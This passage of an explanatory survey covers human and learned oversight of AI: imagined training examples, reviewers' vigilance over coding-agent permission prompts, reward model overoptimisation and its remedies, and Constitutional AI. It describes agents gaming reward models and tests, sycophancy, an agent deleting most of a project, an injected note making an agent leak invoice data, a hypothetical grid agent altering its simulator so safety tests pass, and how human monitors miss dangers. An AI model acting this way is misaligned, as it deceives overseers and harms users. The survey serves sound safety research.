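where J measures how useful a label would be, p is the probability of the behaviour according to the learned model, and λ sets how realistic the examples must be. The researchers used four versions of J. One favours behaviour on which several reward models disagree, and another favours behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. A third picks out what the reward model scores highest, which exposes bad behaviour that it wrongly rewards. The last picks out what it scores lowest, and so supplies examples of danger that would otherwise be rare. In a car-racing game, leaving out these low-scoring examples did the most harm.

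In a simple navigation task, the agent trained far from a trap and then had to start close to it. With imagined examples, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. With labels on real behaviour only, the reward model recognised no unsafe states and the agent failed 75% of the time. The advantage came from the change of starting point, since imagined examples did no better than real ones, and sometimes worse, when training and test conditions were the same.

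These labels came from a program that knew the right answers, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much time people would need. People may also struggle to make sense of the examples. In the racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that unrestricted optimisation produced incomprehensible images, so they had to keep the examples close to what was possible under the model.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* repeated the approach with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent eight hours each exploring the platform, and the 160 hours of work produced about 10 million frames for training the model of the environment. One more person then watched 700 imagined clips and drew a curve for each, showing how good or bad every moment was. This took 10 hours. (The paper also gives 90 seconds as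 the time per curve, which would make it more than 17.)

Judging danger took only about 6% of the total human time, and 250 curves would have worked almost as well as 700. Most of the time went into showing the program how the world works. The curves were still worth the effort, because agents trained on simple good, unsafe and neutral labels barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the simple labels included very few examples of success, whereas a curve also shows whether the agent is getting closer.

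An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. It did then collect all three apples, while the new agent averaged two. With the new method, contractors' mistakes caused every fall during training. Removing the recordings of those falls from the training data did not significantly change the finished agent's safety.

The approach depends on having many people who can explore safely. Twenty contractors can walk around a platform, but few people can fly a helicopter near its limits. The approach also relies to some extent on nearly unsafe situations that people can visit and mark as bad. The paper's counter-example is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate situations between a safe grip and a broken cup. Practice with plastic cups might help if what the model learns carries over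 to porcelain.

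## How reliable are the people who supervise?

A blocker learns from a person's decisions, and a test of the blocker counts a failure only if a person recognises it. Both steps assume that the person is right. This assumption was reasonable in Pong, where anyone can see that a paddle is about to cross a line, but it is less reasonable when the danger is rare, when the person must watch for a long time, or when the request on the screen does not show what the action will do.

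### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for brief, occasional signals. After about half an hour they were clearly missing more of them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be attentive had no effect.

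Psychologists still disagree about what declines when people keep watch for a long time. Watchers may get worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report one. They may also stop looking for a while, which Klein and Feltmate point out is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. Not looking is especially risky when an overseer has to approve each action, because the agent waits for a response and the overseer may click "yes" without checking, just to let the work continue.

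Rarity also causes misses, even among experts who can take as much time as they want. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the images the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. The change of setting could also have affected the results, but lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation for the higher miss rate in the hospital, because the radiologists believed that real patients depended on them there.

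The untrained Pong agent proposed catastrophic actions about as rarely as cancer appeared in the hospital's mammograms, and the experienced agent proposed them far less often. Nobody has measured how many dangers people miss when dangers are that rare, but the mammogram results suggest that human supervision becomes less reliable, as well as more time-consuming, as the agent becomes safer.

People also relax when a machine is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automated systems and decision aids, concludes that operators overlook automation failures when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone does not prevent it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. A programmer who approves a good coding agent's actions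 while thinking about the program itself is in this position.

### One dangerous command among ordinary requests

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people answer these requests. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Its auto mode replaces most requests to the user with a permission checker, a language model that allows or blocks proposed actions.

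A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permissions. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

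| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' miss rate was therefore 86%, against 11% for the checker. The middle column also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands the checker let through, but should have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's. Those six would have raised the combined share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

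Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than the same person at different times. The decline fits Mackworth's finding, but fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers blocked so few dangerous commands, because those who had seen few prompts still let through 83% of them.

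Low stakes are another possible reason. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing there could do damage. A developer connected to a company's live database would probably look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle one. With over a thousand testers, chance could shift the result by only about two percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty is about how well the setting represents real work.

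Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in the article that announced it as the new default. The company published no false-block rate for either side of this experiment, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a comment with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the main conclusion. He calls confirmation fatigue real and agrees that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the checker still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

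People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope ones. The sessions took about 11 minutes, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, so neither tiredness nor the rarity of such actions had much effect on the results.

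Some of the remaining 40% may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%. The two experiments measured different things, and neither 13.6% nor 59.6% is a general figure for human reliability.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

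Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code. Because most requests are harmless, this rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% and someone who never reads the requests approves 100%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which shows that they read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so differences in attention may not fully explain the gap between the two rates.

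The settings people choose are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users had decided not to receive some or all requests, which goes further than reviewing them carelessly.

The company also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

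Users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce such a gap even if both modes were equally safe. The way sessions were flagged could also produce one. For example, two equally harmful modes might each have the same total number of sessions, including six with serious harm. If the system flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automatic ones, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6% and 2.4%. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds only modest support.

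### What developers say, and what goes wrong

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver some code and read none of it.

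These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have grown less careful than said so. The volunteers may also have had stronger views on permissions than most users. Still, they described a sensible way to ration attention. Three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater system privileges, and almost all were more willing to let an agent read than change things.

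Rationing attention in this way works only if the request shows what kind of action it is. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. They analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. Human review was a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. (A few reports involved both.)

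Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how reversible the damage was, 40% involved losses that the user could not fully recover, and only 31% were easy to put right. One user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

We can't calculate a miss rate from public reports, because people seldom write about dangerous commands they noticed and refused, and nobody knows how many sessions were harmless. Mistakes by the model contributed to the harm in 168 of the 290 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed in 218, so better human review was only one of several ways to prevent it. The reports do confirm that blanket approval and unclear prompts both lead to real losses, which the experiments could only simulate.

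### Matching the remedy to the cause

Reviewers make mistakes for different reasons, so one remedy will not fix them all. They make more mistakes as they tire from handling many requests, and recover after a rest. An uninformative request misleads even a fresh, careful reviewer. A reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge can be wrong even when the request includes all the relevant information.

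In Yan's experiment, people who were asked less often, which is the obvious remedy for fatigue, were no better at blocking unwanted actions than people who saw every request. This second group received ten requests instead of 18, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions, and blocked 53.9% of the unwanted ones. A third group set standing rules beforehand, but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. An 11-minute session is a weak test of a remedy for fatigue, but the results show that people don't automatically use the attention they save on the requests that remain.

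Test cases can make danger seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding displays that always contained a T, and pointing it out after each answer, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. The benefit seems to come mainly from making targets appear more common, rather than from the feedback. Many airports already add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage, mostly to train and monitor the screeners. An employer could do the same with permission prompts, using harmless imitations of dangerous commands like the one in Anthropic's experiment.

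There are two drawbacks. When Becker and colleagues used two kinds of target, the students improved mainly on the kind that appeared often in the test cases, so a reviewer trained on fake deletions might still miss a leaked password. False alarms can also increase. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts at a remedy, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

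Some requests don't give supervisors enough information to judge them, and the evidence on fixing this is more encouraging. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full data. In the paper's experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

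| What the reviewer saw | Miss rate | False-block rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Answering 100 requests a day would take about 55 minutes with the best display, instead of 27. Unless the number of requests falls, better information therefore leaves supervisors less time for rest, which they also need to counter fatigue.

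Zhong and colleagues propose a way to give users more information with fewer interruptions. Their file system holds back all of the agent's changes until the end of the session, when the user reviews their actual effects together. It still prompts the user immediately before the agent reads something sensitive, because a leaked password can't be undone. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action, and that the strongest warnings should be reserved for irreversible actions.

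When the reviewer lacks expertise, the remedy is training or a different reviewer. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found that certified screeners detected more than novices, even when the novices had an automated aid. But the aid did help the novices, so it may be worth having where experts are scarce.

But an aid that is sometimes wrong can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. Expertise gave some protection, but the share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists. The system was simulated and was wrong more often than a hospital would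 accept, so the figures probably don't apply directly to practice.

### When human mistakes become training data

A person who misses a dangerous action lets it through once, but if a blocker then learns from that decision, the mistake can affect everything it supervises. If a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers had labelled the 120 catastrophic examples in Pong, about 16 would have been labelled "blocked", and the other 104 would have trained the blocker to allow catastrophes. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as evidence of what the user wants, since it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline.

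Missed dangers also weaken the evidence from a clean test record. The limit of 3/n on the failure rate p holds only if the person notices every failure. If the person notices only a fraction d, failures come to light at a rate of p·d rather than p, and the limit rises to

p ≈ 3/(n·d).

The limit is 4.3/n with the radiologists' 70% detection rate and 22/n with the testers' 13.6%. At the testers' rate, three million observations without a reported failure would support a limit of about one in 136,000 instead of one in a million.

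The formula assumes that each failure has the same chance of going unnoticed. More observations or a second reviewer can compensate for random lapses of attention, but not for a kind of danger that the reviewers never recognise. For that danger, d is zero, and no number of observations can establish an upper bound on how often it occurs.

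## How do people's comparisons become a reward model, and when does it fail?

A blocker learns from yes-or-no decisions about single actions. Developers of large language models more often ask people which of two answers is better. They fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons can score millions of new answers without people judging each one, so it has become the most widely used learned model of human judgement.

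### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 1 more than B, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. This is Jeon and colleagues' formula for human choices, with two options and β set to 1. Similarly, the gap between two chess ratings predicts how often the stronger player will win.

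The scores are unknown at first, so the developers use a neural network that reads an answer and outputs a score. They then use the formula to calculate how probable each recorded choice was, given the network's scores. The loss for a comparison is −ln P, where P is the calculated probability of the person's choice. If the probability of choosing A was 73%, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss.

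The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A reward model therefore has no score that means "unacceptable". It can rank a harmful answer below a harmless one, but if every answer is harmful, it still ranks one of them first.

The developers then train the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In the form given by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

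R(x, y) = r(x, y) − c·ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π₀(y|x) is the probability of that answer before training, π(y|x) is its probability now, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is 4.6c. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. It is zero if training has changed nothing.

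### Human feedback on less than 1% of the behaviour

Learning from comparisons had worked only on fairly simple tasks before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended it to Atari games and simulated robots. The agent never saw the game's score. Contractors read a sentence or two about the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the better one. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. Their choices updated the reward model while the agent kept practising against the current version, and the agent's latest behaviour supplied new clips to compare.

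| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to agents trained on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Consistent backflips, landing upright |

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Using even fewer labels would have made little difference to the total cost.

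The Pong blocker also took about five hours of human time. But Christiano's contractors watched clips of what the agent had already done, so their choices could not prevent any harm during training. Comparisons therefore suit agents that practise in a simulator, or language models whose draft answers nobody acts on.

People also had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on comparisons of early play and had captured only part of the task.

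### When the score rises and the quality falls

The Pong failure is a case of overoptimisation, in which the agent's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its behaviour stalls or falls. A reward model is most accurate on behaviour like its training data, and optimising against it produces behaviour unlike that data. The Road Runner agent got past its blocker in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem partly to reward models compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore get the same score, and the fabricated one is easier to produce.

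Measuring overoptimisation with people would take new human judgements at every stage of training. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They could then optimise a policy against a smaller model and check the policy's score from the gold model at any point.

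They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers takes d to 3 and the gain down to 0.75, even though the answers look better than ever to the reward model. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

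Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty mostly acted like stopping training early. It kept the policy from going too far but didn't improve the true score at any given divergence. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

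A deployed model showed a related failure in 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, most tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. A few expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

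A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly might not have prevented this, since some users give a thumbs-up to flattery. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second gap, between what people choose and what they want.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the true score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

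√min(ln M, K).

We can see why by treating optimisation as choosing from N random answers. Suppose their true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For large N, the best answer is about σ√(2 ln N) better than the average one. This gain grows very slowly, since squaring N multiplies it by only √2.

Both K and M limit the size of the pile. Choosing the best of N answers takes a divergence of about ln N, so a limit of K allows a choice among roughly eᴷ answers. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. Only a share p of the covered answers will be relevant to any one prompt, which leaves about 2pM to choose from. The smaller pile sets the limit, and Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

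σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

They also show that a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when K and the number of relevant answers are large. If people compare every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers, the comparisons reveal the group's full ranking, and the policy can pick the best relevant answer. The result also holds when people choose inconsistently in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.

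A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of user questions and built 300 pairs of answers for each. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest true gain as they varied the strength of optimisation.

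For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in best-of-n gains, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √ln M when the labels were noisy. With the two larger models and exact labels, √ln M fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin. These results are strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root.

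When data is the limit, the simple law predicts that going from 10,000 to 100 million comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 41%, because the gain scales with √(ln M) and ln M doubles from 9.2 to 18.4. At four seconds per comparison, the time needed rises from 11 hours to 111,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. The return is somewhat better if little of the data applies to any one prompt, with the upper limit rising by 65% when p is 1%. If the gain were proportional to ln M instead, it would double. These gains are all extrapolations, since the largest experiment used 300,000 comparisons.

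The law also suggests that K, the limit on how far the policy may move, should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller limit wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human labels or with a policy they trained themselves. They only selected or reweighted answers from an existing model.

### Good on average, ignorant of rare harm

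All of these results concern average quality, which a rare disaster barely affects. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains advice that could kill someone. People making 100,000 comparisons would see 200,000 answers, about two of them dangerous. A reward model could get both comparisons wrong and lose only 0.002 percentage points of accuracy.

The formula for human time from the Atari experiments applies here too. The Pong blocker needed 120 examples. If one comparison in 50,000 includes a dangerous answer, collecting 120 such answers would take six million comparisons, or about 6,700 hours at four seconds each.

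A limit on divergence doesn't reliably keep rare harm rare, because a policy can use all the divergence it is allowed on one kind of answer. Raising the probability of a disastrous answer from one in a million to one in a hundred takes a divergence of only 0.08. Choosing the better of two answers has a larger divergence, 0.19, but at most doubles the probability of any answer. The same divergence can therefore carry very different risks, depending on the optimisation method.

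Reinforcement learning would make such a change only if the reward model gave the disastrous answer a very high score by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the danger depends on how common extreme mistakes are. If the probability of a mistake falls quickly as its size grows, relaxing the KL penalty can bring large true improvements. If it falls slowly, some policies reach an arbitrarily high score while doing no better than the original model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to fit the first, safer case, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

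Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable agents. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid each trick they thought of, but they could not list every possible one.

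Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum amount of information that people must supply to make such a reward safe. It is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome proves unattainable. They suggest that there could be millions or billions of alternatives for the coding agent. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. Real reward models generalise better than that. For example, a model that has learned to penalise a blackout in one city will probably penalise a blackout in another. The bound therefore probably exaggerates the problem for familiar harms, and is more relevant to harms unlike anything in the data. They also prove that an agent can benefit from a reward containing very little information if something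 limits how hard the agent optimises.

### Do the remedies work?

The oldest remedy is to collect fresh labels. After each round of training, people compare the policy's latest answers and developers retrain the reward model. If total distance d stays the same, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting training into k rounds adds β·d·ln k to the true score, so each extra round helps less than the one before.

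Wolf and colleagues tested up to four rounds, again with a large reward model standing in for people, and collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the latest ones. For most versions of the method, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version they tried. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, whereas restarting from the original model was more robust. Fresh labels are useful for safety because they let people see what the policy has started to do, but a new fault must be fairly common to appear in a sample of 1,000 prompts.

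An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early study of the idea. The benefit depends on how far the models make the same mistakes. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four real reward models were worth only about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. (They measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four, so the true figure may be higher.)

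In another test, they used reward models to pick one of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The 32 answers included a correct one for about 37% of the problems. An ensemble that averaged five models picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and the best single model did so for 7.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The ensemble did 2.8 percentage points better than a typical single model and overstated the quality of the chosen answers much less.

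Some developers use an ensemble of reward models and score an answer more cautiously when the models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) generalises this by replacing the single score with a probability distribution, from which it calculates an adjusted reward. But Afrin and Shihab prove that a mistake shared by every model cannot show up as disagreement. If none of the models was trained on examples of a certain danger, they may all confidently give it high scores, and cautious scoring will not lower the reward.

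Caution during one stage of training can also do harm later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models that were kept closer to their starting point while learning from stored data exploited their reward model more when they later learned from new attempts. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes training that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. This improved results in the worst quarter and worst eighth of cases, with the largest gains where safety labels and preference labels disagreed. But even a worst-eighth case is far more common than a one-in-100,000 disaster.

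The most promising recent remedy is to deliberately search for the reward model's mistakes. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to find bad answers that the reward model scored highly, and a classifier, the auditor, to recognise such answers from the reward model's internal activity. During the policy's training, they lowered the reward of any answer the auditor flagged. The table shows results for one 8-billion-parameter model. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means passing programming tests by tricks such as writing the expected outputs into the code.

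| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| No remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits found | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble reduced both faults moderately but made the model much less helpful. The auditor nearly eliminated the extra sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness, but test gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. Auditors trained on one fault also helped against others, so they had learned more than a list of known exploits.

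However, Beigi and colleagues chose faults that they already knew how to measure and that appeared in more than half of cases when no remedy was applied. To find a rare catastrophe, someone who knows what it would look like has to direct the search, as Ziegler and colleagues' contractors did when they searched for violent sentences that the classifier would miss.

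## Can another AI model supply the labels?

Human comparisons take a long time to collect and go out of date. If developers change their minds about which requests a model should refuse, people have to judge a new set of answers. Developers can instead write down a principle once and have a language model use it to label every training example. This model is a learned overseer. People write its instructions and check its work instead of judging each answer.

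### Principles in place of harm labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known early version in *Constitutional AI*. They began with a language model trained on human comparisons to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. After each answer, they instructed the model to point out what was harmful and then rewrite the answer. They repeated this four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 short principles at random. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

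The second stage resembled training on human comparisons. The new model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt. Another language model compared them using a randomly chosen principle, such as preferring what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Its probabilities became the label, so an answer given a probability of 80% counted as 80% preferred. These labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to 182,831 of these machine comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

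Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the new one less harmful than models trained on human harm labels, and similarly helpful. It also explained its objections instead of giving evasive replies. Part of this advantage probably came from better instructions. The workers who supplied the older human labels had chosen the less harmful answer, which was often an unexplained refusal, while those who judged the final models were told to prefer an explanation. With too much training, the new model also became preachy and began adding stock reassurances to its answers, a familiar sign of overoptimisation.

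An early version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes training the company's Claude models in the same two stages, with no human data on harmlessness. People still wrote the principles and 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and supplied every comparison about helpfulness.

### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the labelling model to decide what counts as harm. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted closer control over OpenAI's models, so they started from a written policy. It sorted requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those it should decline with sympathy, which were mostly about self-harm. They then broke the policy down into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises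 the user".

A language model, the grader, estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true. The total reward is

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where R_helpful comes from a reward model fitted to human comparisons about helpfulness, and the weights w determine how much each statement matters. Suppose that refusing has a weight of 2 and criticising the user has a weight of −1.5. A polite refusal with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.1 gains 1.75, but a scolding one with 0.95 and 0.9 gains only 0.55.

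A fitting program found the weights without human ratings. For each prompt, a model wrote one ideal answer, two flawed ones and one unacceptable one, and the program adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked these answers correctly. The researchers did label 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader agreed with the researchers on 93.6% of statements, and the smallest on only 43.8%.

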